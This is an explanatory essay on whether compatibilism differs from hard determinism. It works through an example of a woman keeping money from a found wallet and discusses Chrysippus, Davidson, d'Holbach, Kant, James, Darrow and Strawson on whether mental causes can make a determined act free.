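# Compatibilism and Hard Determinism: Whether Mental Causes Make a Difference to Free Will

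## Determinism and the three positions on free will

Free will is, roughly, the control people have over their choices and actions when what they do is up to them. The problem of free will and determinism is whether anyone could have this control if everything that happens, including human choices, follows from the past and the laws of nature. Ancient Greek and Roman philosophers debated this problem in a form much like its present one, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Medieval philosophers asked instead whether God's foreknowledge left people free, and the rise of science turned the debate back to causes.

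Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could be free even if determinism is true. Hard determinists hold that they could not, and that determinism is true, so no one is free. Libertarians (the term here is unrelated to politics) agree with hard determinists that free will and determinism are incompatible, but they think we do have free will and conclude that determinism is false.

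Defenders of all three positions, including hard determinists, can accept that mental causes such as desires, beliefs, reasoning and decisions help to bring about what people do. They disagree about whether the right mental causes are enough for free will when those causes came from earlier ones that the person never controlled.

### What determinism is

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, Peter van Inwagen (1975) defined determinism with two claims. The first is that for every instant, there is a proposition that expresses the state of the entire physical world at that instant. The second is that if A and B are any two such propositions, A and the laws of physics together logically entail B, meaning that A and the laws cannot be true while B is false. Let P₀ describe the world at some moment before a certain judge was born, let L be all the laws of physics, and let P describe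 the world at a moment when the judge's hand stays down. If determinism is true, P₀ and L entail P.

Under this definition, a description of the world at noon must not include facts about later times, such as "a hand will go up ten seconds later". If it could, every description would already contain the future, and determinism would be true by definition, whatever the laws of nature were like. In van Inwagen's version, the present and the laws fix the past as well as the future. The debate about free will needs only the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes everything that happens later.

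Determinism does not imply predictability, because the laws of nature can fix an outcome that nobody could ever work out. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, no intelligence that is part of a world like ours could have the computing power for Laplace's forecast. In chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, even forecasting one small part of the world may be impossible. Conversely, some parts of a world could be highly predictable even if the world as a whole was not deterministic.

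Determinism is different from the claim that every event has a cause, though older writers often treated the two as one. A cause can make its effect likelier without guaranteeing it. Suppose that faulty wiring starts a fire, and that the laws of nature gave it only a one-in-three chance of doing so. The wiring still caused the fire. In a world with such laws, every event might have a cause, yet determinism would be false. Philosophers now generally accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). Whether determinism guarantees a cause for every event is less clear, since that depends on the right theory of causation. In *Free Will*, Derk Pereboom defines causal determinism as the thesis that every event has "causal antecedents that render it inevitable", where "inevitable" adds the guarantee that causation alone doesn't provide.

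Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is also independent of determinism. Nonphysical minds could obey strict laws, so determinism could be true even if physicalism were false. A purely physical world could have probabilistic laws, in which case determinism would be false. Accepting determinism therefore doesn't commit someone to any view about what thoughts are made of, or to the claim that thoughts have no effects.

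Physicists have not settled whether our world is deterministic. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the smallest scales, gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Pereboom describes both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations of it. In David Bohm's interpretation, hidden variables fix every outcome. Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory is also deterministic, although events look random to an observer confined to one of the worlds. The interpretation of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber is indeterministic, because particles undergo random jumps.

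Even real randomness among particles might cancel out long before it affected a decision. Pereboom points out that if every human action were 99.9 percent probable given its causes, people would technically escape determination, but it would make no practical difference. Hard determinists therefore don't need to claim that determinism is strictly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism counts as hard determinists those who think determinism is "close enough to being true" in the ways that bear on free will.

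### Who accepts what

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Philosophers define this more precisely using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Compatibilists hold that at least one deterministic possible world contains a creature with free will, and incompatibilists hold that none does. Neither position includes a claim about the actual world, whereas soft determinism, hard determinism and libertarianism all do.

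| Position | Could people have free will if determinism were true? | Is determinism true? | Do we have free will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | No claim | No claim |
| Soft determinism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incompatibilism | No | No claim | No claim |
| Hard determinism | No | Yes | No |
| Libertarianism | No | No | Yes |

Compatibilism as such cannot be the same thesis as hard determinism, because the two contradict each other in the first column. They also stand differently towards evidence. If physicists proved tomorrow that the laws at work in human brains are thoroughly chancy, hard determinists would have to give up their view, while compatibilists could keep theirs. Some compatibilists take no side on whether determinism is true. It is even possible to be a compatibilist and believe that we lack free will. Pereboom's example is someone who thinks determinism harmless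 to freedom but also thinks that conscious willing never produces our actions. (Pereboom notes this as a broader use of the word. On the definition that Pereboom mainly works with, a compatibilist also believes that we have free will.)

The charge that the two views are really one is therefore a charge against soft determinism. Soft and hard determinists both believe that the world is determined, and they can give the same account of how any action came about, from the person's genes and schooling to the last movement of a muscle. They disagree only about whether to call the action free, and a critic may well suspect that this is a difference in vocabulary. The adjectives "hard" and "soft", coined by the American philosopher William James, encourage the suspicion because they suggest two attitudes toward a single doctrine. In a 1983 passage quoted on the website The Information Philosopher,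 van Inwagen said he had "no use" for either label, or for "libertarianism", and preferred to argue directly about whether free will and determinism are compatible.

### Two senses of "free will"

The outcome of that argument can depend on what "free will" means. Van Inwagen defines it as the ability to act otherwise than one does. Someone who denies free will in this sense holds that people can only ever do what they actually do. Many other philosophers start from moral responsibility and use the term to mean whatever control over an action a person needs to be responsible for it.

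Pereboom reaches these two senses by elimination, looking for definitions that leave the parties something to disagree about. He rules out "freedom from being determined by causes beyond one's control" because determinism would exclude it by definition, leaving compatibilists no position to defend. He also rules out "the ability to act for reasons" because virtually everyone agrees that people have it. He accepts the ability to do otherwise because the parties can disagree about whether people have it.

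The control needed for responsibility is easier to specify once the kind of responsibility is clear. Hardly anyone thinks determinism stops us from blaming a wrongdoer to reform them or repair a relationship. The contested kind of responsibility involves basic desert, which is deserving blame or praise simply for having acted as one did.

A philosopher can be a compatibilist about one of these and not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes some compatibilists who argue that a determined person can still do otherwise, and others who deny that responsibility requires this ability. Determinism also raises two worries. The first is that it seems to leave each person only one possible future. The second is that it seems to put the origin of every action in events before the person's birth, so that no one is the ultimate source of any action. A person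 is the ultimate source of an action only if it originates in them and nothing outside them was already sufficient for it. Someone could be satisfied on the first point and still be troubled by the second.

### Skeptics today, and what philosophers believe

Few of those who now deny free will rest their case on the truth of determinism. Since physics leaves the matter open, Pereboom reports, most skeptics argue that we lack the disputed kind of free will whether or not the world is deterministic. Two such views have names:

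- Hard incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out the free will needed for basic desert, and that the sorts of indeterminism we might plausibly have would not supply it either. Pereboom holds it, and concludes that our having such free will is highly unlikely.
- Impossibilism is the view that creatures like us could not have free will in any possible world, whatever its laws. Galen Strawson is its best-known defender.

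Impossibilists think that no world contains free will, whether or not it is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism treats this view as a third option beside compatibilism and incompatibilism, because strict incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, it is the reason we lack free will. Hard determinism is the version of skepticism about free will in which the issue about mental causes is simplest, and newer skeptics still need its reasoning for the case in which determinism is true.

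Together, these skeptics are a minority among academic philosophers. PhilPapers' *Free will* reports that of 1,758 respondents to this question in the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 59.2 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 percent libertarianism and 11.2 percent "no free will". A further 4.6 percent were undecided, and 2.5 percent thought the question too unclear to answer.

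In a comparison of similar groups of departments, support for compatibilism rose slightly, from 59.1 percent in 2009 to 62.8 percent in 2020, while support for "no free will" fell from 12.2 to 10.0 percent. The question did not cover whether determinism is true, so we cannot tell from the figures how many compatibilists are soft determinists or how many skeptics are hard determinists.

### Ana and the wallet

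Suppose that determinism is true, and consider an ordinary small wrong. Ana is waiting for a late bus when she notices a wallet under the bench. It holds 300 euros in notes and a card with the owner's name and address. No one else is at the stop. She takes out the notes, puts them in her coat and leaves the wallet where it was.

The chain of causes starts long before the bus stop. Ana grew up in a home where money was always short and her parents called found money luck. Last year her employer closed, and she borrowed to cover the rent. A repayment of 280 euros is due on Friday. She did not choose the home she grew up in or cause the firm to close.

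Seeing the wallet adds new causes to these old ones. Ana comes to believe that the notes would cover the repayment, that she could easily find the owner, and that nobody is watching. She wants to be rid of the debt. She also wants, less strongly, to be a person who gives things back. She weighs these desires for a minute or so. She pictures the owner searching through coat pockets, then the next letter from the lender, and tells herself that anyone who carries 300 euros around can spare it. She decides to keep the money. Now she has an intention, signals run from her brain to her arm muscles, and her hand closes on the notes.

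Nobody has threatened Ana. She is not ill or drugged, no one has tampered with her mind, and she knows that what she is doing is wrong.

How free Ana seems depends a lot on which part of the causal chain we consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism includes a similar case, in which a man called Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. The nearby causes are that the football has started, that Ted is a little thirsty, and that he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. These look like good reasons to get a beer and hardly like a threat to his freedom. But if determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature also entail that Ted will get the beer, and he had no control over anything about the world in 1900. Both descriptions of Ted's action are true, and two similar descriptions are true of Ana's.

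At the bus stop, Ana understood the situation, had reasons on both sides and acted on the ones that weighed more with her. Many compatibilists think free will consists in this kind of thing. A hard determinist can accept this account of what Ana did and reply that she had no say in the causes that made her think and act that way. A libertarian will agree with the hard determinist about this Ana, but add that real people who find wallets are not always like her, because the past does not always settle what they will do. So the question is what Ana's beliefs, desires, weighing and decision contribute to her hand closing, and whether that contribution can make the act free when the past had already settled it.

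## What a decision does in a determined chain

If the past had already settled that Ana would take the money, her minute of weighing can look like wasted effort, as though the notes would have ended up in her coat whatever she decided. Ancient philosophers called a general form of this thought the lazy argument, because anyone who obeyed it would never do anything. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC; Rackham's translation, 1942), gives the version about a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor:

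1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument can be made just as well without the word "fate", by saying that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. Both versions go wrong in the first two steps, because even if it is certain that you will recover, it does not follow that you will recover whatever you do.

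Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, had to answer the lazy argument because he believed that everything happens by fate, meaning an unbroken series of connected events. He replied that some events are "co-fated", so that one is fated together with another it depends on. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", since that is how the son will come about. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. In the same way, the patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

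For the sick person, this means that if the treatment is what cures the disease, a fate that includes the cure also includes the treatment and the decision to send for it. Accepting the lazy argument can cause a patient to stay in bed without treatment and die.

Chrysippus thought that some facts, which he called simple, were fixed regardless of what anyone did. His example was the day of Socrates' death. A determinist shouldn't agree, because if determinism is true, the day of a death depends on earlier events like everything else, and those events may well include what the person does.

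### The push and the shape

Chrysippus's critics had a better objection, which grants that our desires and decisions have effects. According to Cicero, they argued that if everything has an earlier cause, so does desire. If the cause of a desire does not lie in us, neither the desire nor anything it produces, including our actions, is in our power. In that case, they concluded, nobody justly earns praise or blame, honours or punishments.

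Chrysippus replied by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A push starts a cylinder moving, but the cylinder keeps rolling because of its shape. Likewise, Chrysippus thought, the sight of something makes an impression on the mind, but whether the person assents to the impression (accepts it and acts on it) depends on what that mind is like. The earlier events that fate supplies are only triggers, which Cicero's account calls "auxiliary and proximate" causes, while the person's own nature is the "perfect and principal" cause.

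The wallet under the bench is a push of this kind. Another passenger, with the same debt and nobody watching, might have taken the wallet to the owner's address. The two passengers' characters can explain why they would act differently, since the wallet is the same for both. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (second century AD; Rolfe's translation, 1927), reports that Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who took refuge in fate as if in a temple, because the harm they did came through their own impulses.

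But the cylinder did not make itself round, and by Gellius's account, Chrysippus thought that nature likewise forms some minds well, so that they meet misfortune fairly easily, while rough and uneducated minds go wrong under the slightest pressure. He counted it as part of fate that bad characters should do bad things. Cicero concluded that Chrysippus had wanted a middle way but had ended up supporting necessity against his will. Cicero's complaint does not refute what the cylinder shows, which is that a determined event can depend on a thing's own nature as well as on what hits it.

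### Acting because of a reason

Ana's desires and beliefs can play the part of the cylinder's shape only if they are causes. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers denied that they were. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this debate, many of them thought in 1963 that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name the decision as a cause of the kneeling. They thought such explanations work by redescribing what someone does. For example, when we learn that a driver who raises an arm means to turn, we understand the movement as a signal.

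The American philosopher Donald Davidson did the most to overturn this view, with a 1963 paper that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He began by arguing that to have a reason for an action, a person must have a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to do them or feeling bound to, and must believe that this action is of that kind. Ana, for example, wants to be rid of the debt and believes that keeping the notes will get rid of it.

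That much makes her action intelligible, but it does not yet explain it, because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. In one of Davidson's examples, a man who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. Either motive gives him a reason to use the poison. He may sincerely believe that he acted out of mercy and be wrong, even though the killing fits that motive. Davidson holds that he is wrong if the merciful reason was not the one that caused the killing. On this view, the word "because" in "he did it because he wanted to spare Charles" has its ordinary causal meaning.

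The redescription theory has trouble with this. Suppose a driver is coming up to a turn, knows that drivers ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises an arm. All this could be true of a driver who was only waving to a friend. If we call the movement a signal, we already assume that the driver made it for that reason, which is what we wanted to explain. Davidson argued that, without a satisfactory rival, only the causal account promised to explain the connection. He did not claim to have proved that no other account could work, so opponents could answer him by producing another account of "because".

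One of their objections was that causes require laws, and there are no strict laws about reasons, since people who receive the same threat do not all respond in the same way. Davidson pointed out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. A causal claim does require a law that covers the two events under some description, but that description may differ from the one in the claim. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, we don't look for a law relating events reported on those pages. Similarly, Ana's action could be determined even if there is no law that people in debt keep the wallets they find.

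Another objection was that a person whose actions have causes is a helpless victim of them. Davidson suspected that this fear comes from imagining an agent behind every cause, so that if Ana did not cause her own action, somebody or something else must have done it to her. Some causes have no agent, and a person's own reasons are among these. Davidson said that such causes make certain events "free and intentional actions", and a hard determinist can agree with all of this except the word "free".

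### The climber

Davidson also described a case in which a person's desire and belief cause the outcome he wants, but he does not bring it about intentionally. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the rope slips. His desire and belief caused him to loosen his hold, but he never chose to let go.

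Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also deviate outside the body, as in an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man got what he wanted, but not in the way he planned, and it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. To handle cases like this one, the philosopher David Armstrong suggested that an act is intentional only if events roughly follow the plan in the agent's reasoning.

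The climber's case is harder because the problem arises between his desire and the movement of his hands. We might require that his desire to be rid of the weight first cause a desire to loosen his grip, and that this second desire cause him to loosen it. But the second desire might unnerve him just as the first did. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be its reasons, though he still held that they must cause it.

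Ana's desires affected her hand through her comparing them and deciding, whereas the climber's desires affected his without any such step. So compatibilists need the right mental causes both to be present and to work in the right way. Hard determinists can draw the same distinction, and they have as much reason to, since they too need to tell what people do from what merely happens to them.

### Had she decided otherwise

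We can distinguish a determined decision from several things people confuse with it by asking whether Ana would still have ended up with the money if she had decided to leave it.

| Case | How the money gets into her coat | If she had decided to leave it | Did her decision help to cause the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | She is destined to go home with it, by one route or another | She would have gone home with it anyway | It may have |
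| Bypassing | Processes in her nerves that her thoughts do not affect move her hand, while she happens to decide on the same thing | Her hand would have taken it anyway | No |
| Physical force | Someone stronger closes her fingers round the notes and pushes her hand into her coat | The notes would have gone in anyway | No |
| Ordinary determined choice | Her desires and beliefs lead to a decision, which moves her hand | The notes would have stayed in the wallet | Yes |

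Fatalism and bypassing fail the test for different reasons. In the legend, Oedipus hears that he will kill his father. To prevent it, he leaves the people he believes are his parents, and so meets his real father on the road. His decision has effects, but under fatalism he would have killed his father whatever he decided. Under bypassing, decisions have no effects, even if they always match what the body does next.

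The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, whose experiments suggest that many people mistake determinism for bypassing, distinguished determinism from both bypassing and fatalism in an interview with Richard Marshall. He described fatalism as the view that certain things will happen no matter what you want or try to do. Determinism suggests nearly the opposite, since it makes the future depend on what happened in the past and on what we do now.

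We can ask what would have followed from a different decision even if determinism is true and the past and the laws allowed Ana only the decision she made. We reason like this about determined events all the time. A plate that broke because it had a crack would have survived without it, even if earlier events made the crack inevitable. In the test, we suppose a different decision and work out what would have come of it, which is a separate question from whether Ana was able to make that decision.

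The test has exceptions, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism says only that, other things being equal, a hand that someone raises by choice would not have gone up without the choice. Suppose Ana's decision moved her hand in the normal way, but if she had decided to leave the notes, a spasm would have closed her fingers on them. The notes would have left the wallet either way, though her decision actually caused their removal. Davidson comments that, in such cases, whether the person does the thing intentionally still depends on her.

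The test can also be too easy to pass. Cicero remarks that a traveller's fine clothes are not the cause of a robbery, although the highwayman might have ignored a shabbier man. He quotes a tragedy by Ennius in which someone wishes that the pines on Mount Pelion had never been cut down, because then there would have been no ship and Medea would never have left home. Cicero says that one might as well wish there had been no mountain. He wanted to reserve the word "cause" for what brings a thing about by its own force. Many philosophers now use the word more broadly, but Ana's decision meets Cicero's stricter demand fairly well, since it set her arm moving.

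### D'Holbach's swimmer

Hard determinists have sometimes written as though our decisions made no difference. In *The System of Nature* (1770), the best-known statement of hard determinism from the French Enlightenment, Baron d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer "obliged to follow the current that carries him along". The swimmer thinks himself free because he sometimes consents to glide with the stream and sometimes does not, but the stream carries him on either way. If life is like that, consent changes nothing, just as it changes nothing under fatalism or physical force. The Stanford entry quotes this passage alongside the idea that determinism makes our choices powerless, an idea that both incompatibilists and compatibilists generally regard as a mistake.

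Yet in the book's own account of action, what a man wants and believes makes a great difference to what happens to him. D'Holbach imagines a man with a violent thirst who comes upon a fountain. He would have drunk, but somebody tells him that the water is poisoned, and he holds back. D'Holbach says that the same motive, the desire to preserve himself, was at work before and after, and that the news changed what it led him to do. If the man is so desperate that he drinks anyway, d'Holbach still explains this by his motives, since he must have thought that he would lose more by enduring the thirst.

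In d'Holbach's account of deliberation, someone who would like a walk but distrusts the weather is drawn first one way and then the other, until one motive proves stronger. He concludes that "choice by no means proves the free-agency of man", because a motive settles the choice and the motive is not in the person's power. He thinks people would be free only if they could choose without any motive or stop their motives from compelling their will. He denies that motives are free, and his argument depends on their being causes.

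Read alone, a few of d'Holbach's sentences could fairly be taken as bypassing, as if the will did nothing, but their context points to a different reading. He writes that man is good or bad, wise or foolish, "without his will going for anything in these various states", and that anyone who went back over a whole day would find that none of his actions had been in the least voluntary. The first remark closes a list of things people do not choose, such as their birth, bodily make-up and habits, so it is more naturally about how they came to be as they are. The second relies on a standard for voluntary acts that no act with a motive could meet, since he at once goes on to describe the motives that "seduced" the person or drew him along.

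D'Holbach called his doctrine "the system of fatalism", but his views on punishment show that he thought people's decisions affect what happens. He argued that education, public opinion and the fear of punishment all change people's wills, and that a judge who sentences a criminal is like an architect who fits gutters to keep the rain from undermining a house. Penal laws can work in this way only if the thought of the penalty alters what people decide and the decision alters what they do. If things happened whatever people decided, threatening punishment would be as useless as calling a doctor is in the lazy argument. D'Holbach also thought it unjust for a society to punish people it had never given an education or honest principles.

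In the same discussion of punishment, d'Holbach describes offenders as borne along on "the stream of their ill-directed desires". The current therefore consists, at least partly, of the person's own desires, which makes the swimmer a poor picture of his theory. A river is separate from the swimmer and can take him where he does not want to go. Ana is not separate from her desires in this way, because no person would remain if we took them all away.

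Determinism, then, is not fatalism, and a hard determinist need not claim that our decisions make no difference. Carneades, who criticised the Stoics in the second century BC, seems to have understood this. Cicero reports that he would not use the lazy argument and argued instead that if everything has earlier causes, then everything happens in a closely woven web of natural connections. In that case, necessity brings everything about, and nothing is in our power. Carneades was sure that some things are in our power, and inferred that not everything happens by fate. D'Holbach accepted that everything has earlier causes and concluded that nothing is in our power. Both arguments allow that decisions, like anything else in the web, can have effects of their own.

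D'Holbach compared the will to a bowl, the heavy ball used in the game of bowls, which keeps to its line until a stronger force turns it aside. Chrysippus could have accepted this account of the bowl's motion, and d'Holbach could have agreed that Chrysippus's cylinder rolls because it is round. They would have disagreed about whether the rolling is the cylinder's own doing when something else made it round.

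## The charge that an inner cause is only another link

Ana did not make her own desires, just as the cylinder did not make itself round. Critics of soft determinism charge that if the past determined those desires, calling her action free because they caused it is only a kinder way of stating hard determinism. The two best-known versions of the charge come from Immanuel Kant and William James, neither of whom was a hard determinist.

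### Kant's turnspit

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant asks how we can judge that a thief ought not to have stolen if earlier events made the theft necessary. He reasons that everything that happens in time follows necessarily from what came before, and that the past is no longer in anyone's power. So whatever the thief does follows from things that are not in his power, and he is never free at the moment of acting.

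Kant then turns to philosophers who try to avoid this conclusion with a "comparative" concept of freedom. They call a movement free when its cause lies inside the thing that moves, in contrast to movements caused by an outside push. A projectile is in free flight when nothing outside is driving it, and a clock moves freely because nobody has to push its hands. On this view, human actions are free in the same way, since they come from our own ideas and the desires those ideas arouse. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, counts David Hume's view among those Kant was rejecting.

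Kant called this move a "wretched subterfuge". He wrote that if we had no other freedom, ours would be no better than that of a turnspit, a machine that rotates meat in front of a fire and turns by itself once somebody winds it up. As Kleingeld explains in *Me, My Will, and I* (2020), a turnspit turns freely, in a sense, when nothing gets in its way, but we don't hold it responsible for turning. Kant thought we would have no better reason to hold people responsible if a psychological mechanism moved them in the same way.

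He recognizes that thoughts differ from springs. He allows that inner causes may come from instinct or reason, and that they may produce actions "by means of ideas and not by bodily movements". Following the philosopher Leibniz, he distinguishes a material automaton, which matter drives, from a spiritual one, which ideas drive. But an idea that determines an action is itself caused by an earlier state of the world, which was caused by a state before that. By the time the person has to act, they can no longer change any of those states. Ana's thought that the notes would cover her repayment is as much a product of the past as the tension in a wound spring.

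Kant adds that it would not help if his existence depended on nothing else, not even on God, so that everything that determined his actions lay within him. His past would still be out of his power at every moment, and he would only continue a series of events that he could never begin. His objection would therefore apply even to someone who had always existed, and it does not depend on the causes of our actions eventually leading outside us.

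Kant was willing to let people call the inner working of ideas "psychological freedom", but he denied that it could support moral responsibility. Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and clergyman, accepted that the will is a mechanism and declared repentance absurd. Kant thought him more candid than people who keep the mechanism in fact and freedom "in words only". He complained that these people agree with Priestley about how a theft comes about but won't admit what follows from it.

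Compatibilists reply that a turnspit does not respond to reasons. It goes on turning when the meat burns. Ana, by contrast, would probably have handed over the wallet with the money in it if she had seen the owner hurrying back to the bus stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism similarly argues that even if determined people have something in common with billiard balls, wind-up toys and puppets, these objects have no minds, and nothing can have free will without a mind.

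This is a good reply to anyone who offers the turnspit as an argument in itself. But it does not answer Kant's argument about the past, since he had already granted that ideas move people and said that this makes no difference. For him, the turnspit illustrates a conclusion he had reached on other grounds.

### James's question of fact

Almost a century later, James, in *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), told an audience of Harvard divinity students that he wanted to get rid of the word "freedom" because everyone approved of it so warmly that both sides claimed it. Hard determinists, the older kind, spoke openly of fatality and the bondage of the will. Soft determinists abhorred such words and said their doctrine's real name was freedom, which James called "a quagmire of evasion".

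He says soft determinists might use "freedom" to mean acting without external constraint, acting rightly, or accepting the law of the whole universe. In any of these senses, he says, we are obviously free at some times and not at others, so there is no problem to discuss. For example, Ana acts without external constraint but does not act rightly.

James thought this talk hid a real question: whether anything could have happened other than what did. Determinists and indeterminists agree that a certain decision occurred, but determinists hold that no other could have occurred in its place. Indeterminists hold that the parts of the universe have "a certain amount of loose play", so two different futures can both be possible until one becomes real.

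James asks his audience to imagine that he walks home along Divinity Avenue. The powers that govern the universe then erase those ten minutes and return him to the door of the lecture hall, with everything as it was, and this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist must say that one of these walks was always impossible. Yet a spectator who watched both could not tell which, since each would fit the past equally well. James concludes that no evidence could settle the question and that people decide it by what seems rational to them.

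Determinism's effect on regret seemed irrational to James. He describes a recent murder at Brockton, in which a man who was bored with his wife lured her to a deserted place, shot her four times, told her he hadn't done it on purpose, and then killed her with a rock. We judge that something else ought to have happened. If determinism is true, nothing else could have, and James thought that a determinist who regrets the murder should regret the whole universe that required it. The determinist might avoid this pessimism by giving up regret as a mistake. But if determinism is true, people's regrets were also necessary, so the universe had to contain those mistakes.

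James saw one way out of this dilemma, supposing that the world exists to deepen our understanding of good and evil, so that crimes and mistaken regrets both serve a purpose. He rejected this view because he thought it leads people to stop caring what they do. He said it makes our horror at the murder a sufficient reason for committing it.

James's charge of evasion is fair against anyone who uses the word "free" to avoid admitting that only one future is possible. It does not apply to a compatibilist who admits this openly, or to one who takes no side on whether determinism is true. Both agree that James's question is a real one, but deny that our freedom depends on the answer.

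James's argument about regret could still be a problem for compatibilists, but he infers too quickly that if something is bad, something else ought to have happened. We can think an earthquake was bad, and wish it had not happened, without believing that the past and the laws of nature allowed anything else. His argument about blame is stronger. He asks what sense there is in condemning ourselves for going wrong "unless the right way was open to us as well". Compatibilists who accept that condition must explain how a determined person could have done otherwise.

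### Darrow's plea and the source argument

Kant and James make the charge partly through ridicule, so the reasoning behind it is easier to see in a speech the American lawyer Clarence Darrow made in 1924. His clients, the teenagers Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, had killed fourteen-year-old Bobby Franks for the thrill of it. According to Singh's *Clarence Darrow, "Plea for Leopold and Loeb"*, Darrow spoke for twelve hours over three days to save them from hanging.

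In *Plea for Leopold and Loeb* (1924), Darrow told the judge, "I am trying to trace causes". He traced the murder to a philosophy of supermen that one of the boys had taken literally, to the boys' friendship, and even to the chance that their parents had met. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he said of one client, "He was not his own father; he was not his own mother". Darrow argued that the boy should not be punished because he had not made himself.

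Darrow also argued that the boys' minds were diseased. Compatibilists can accept this ordinary excuse, but it would not help Ana, who is healthy. The claim that nobody is responsible unless he made himself would excuse her and everyone else.

Taken literally, Darrow's demand has little to do with determinism. As the Stanford entry points out, people do make themselves in the way that they make gardens and dinners, with materials and help that they did not create. No human being makes anything from scratch, whatever the laws of nature are like. The entry therefore gives a more careful version of the argument, which asks only that some of our choices should begin with us. It runs roughly as follows:

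1. People act freely, in the way that responsibility requires, only if they are the ultimate source of at least some of their choices.
2. If determinism is true, events and circumstances outside people's control ultimately cause everything that they do.
3. People whose every action has such causes are not the ultimate source of any of their choices.
4. So, if determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of any choice.
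5. So, if determinism is true, nobody ever acts freely or is morally responsible.

We can apply this to Ana by working backwards from her hand. It closed on the notes because she had decided to keep them, and she decided that because of her debt and her upbringing. If determinism is true, the state of the world before her birth, together with the laws of nature, was already sufficient for her hand to close, and nothing in the chain of causes from then on began with her.

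The second premise assumes that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. Some philosophers doubt this. Suppose that a boulder rolls towards a walker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it sounds odd to say that the boulder caused the walker to survive. This doubt does not help compatibilists much, because an incompatibilist can restate the premise without the word "cause" by saying that, if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws were sufficient for what Ana did, and that this is enough to stop her from being its ultimate source.

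Compatibilists therefore reject the first premise, while hard determinists and many libertarians accept the whole argument.

One reason to reject the first premise is that a person can be the source of an act without being its ultimate source. A spring is the source of a river even though rain feeds the spring, and a novelist is the source of a novel even though other people taught her to write. In this ordinary sense, Ana is the source of the theft, while her parents are not, since they didn't know about the wallet and made no decision about it.

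Another reason is that an earlier cause does not cancel a later one. Darrow wrote as though we had to trace blame back along the chain to something that nobody had caused. But Ana's upbringing affected the notes only by influencing what she wanted and how she weighed it. Learning about her childhood may lead us to blame her less, or to blame other people as well, but it does not show that the decision was someone else's.

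Incompatibilists can grant that Ana's decision was hers and that it had effects. They object that earlier events gave her both the decision and the character behind it, and that it is unfair to blame people for passing on what they were given. Compatibilists can answer that "passing on" describes what a wire does better than what Ana did, since she pictured the owner's distress and then talked herself out of caring.

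### Strawson's Basic Argument

Compatibilists also object that if freedom requires an ultimate source, nobody could be free even if determinism were false. Galen Strawson, the impossibilist, agrees. The "Basic Argument" that Strawson (1994) sets out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* goes as follows, in a slightly shortened form:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, including what you want and value.
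2. So, to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and your choice must have succeeded.
4. You could not have made a reasoned choice of this kind unless you already had some preferences or values to choose by.
5. So you must be truly responsible for those preferences and values, which means that you must have chosen them too.
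6. To choose them, you would have needed still earlier preferences and values, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose that at nineteen Ana noticed how much other people's troubles upset her and trained herself to care less. She would then have helped make herself the person who later kept the money. But she would have done this because she already admired tough people, or was tired of being upset. If she had chosen those motives too, some earlier preference must have guided that choice. Eventually we reach Ana as a small child, whose preferences came from heredity and early experience.

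Strawson grants that people can change themselves, but he denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for how they turn out. He thinks people who make an enormous effort to become better are lucky to have the sort of character that leads them to try. "In the end, luck swallows everything", he writes in an encyclopedia article that appears online as The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*.

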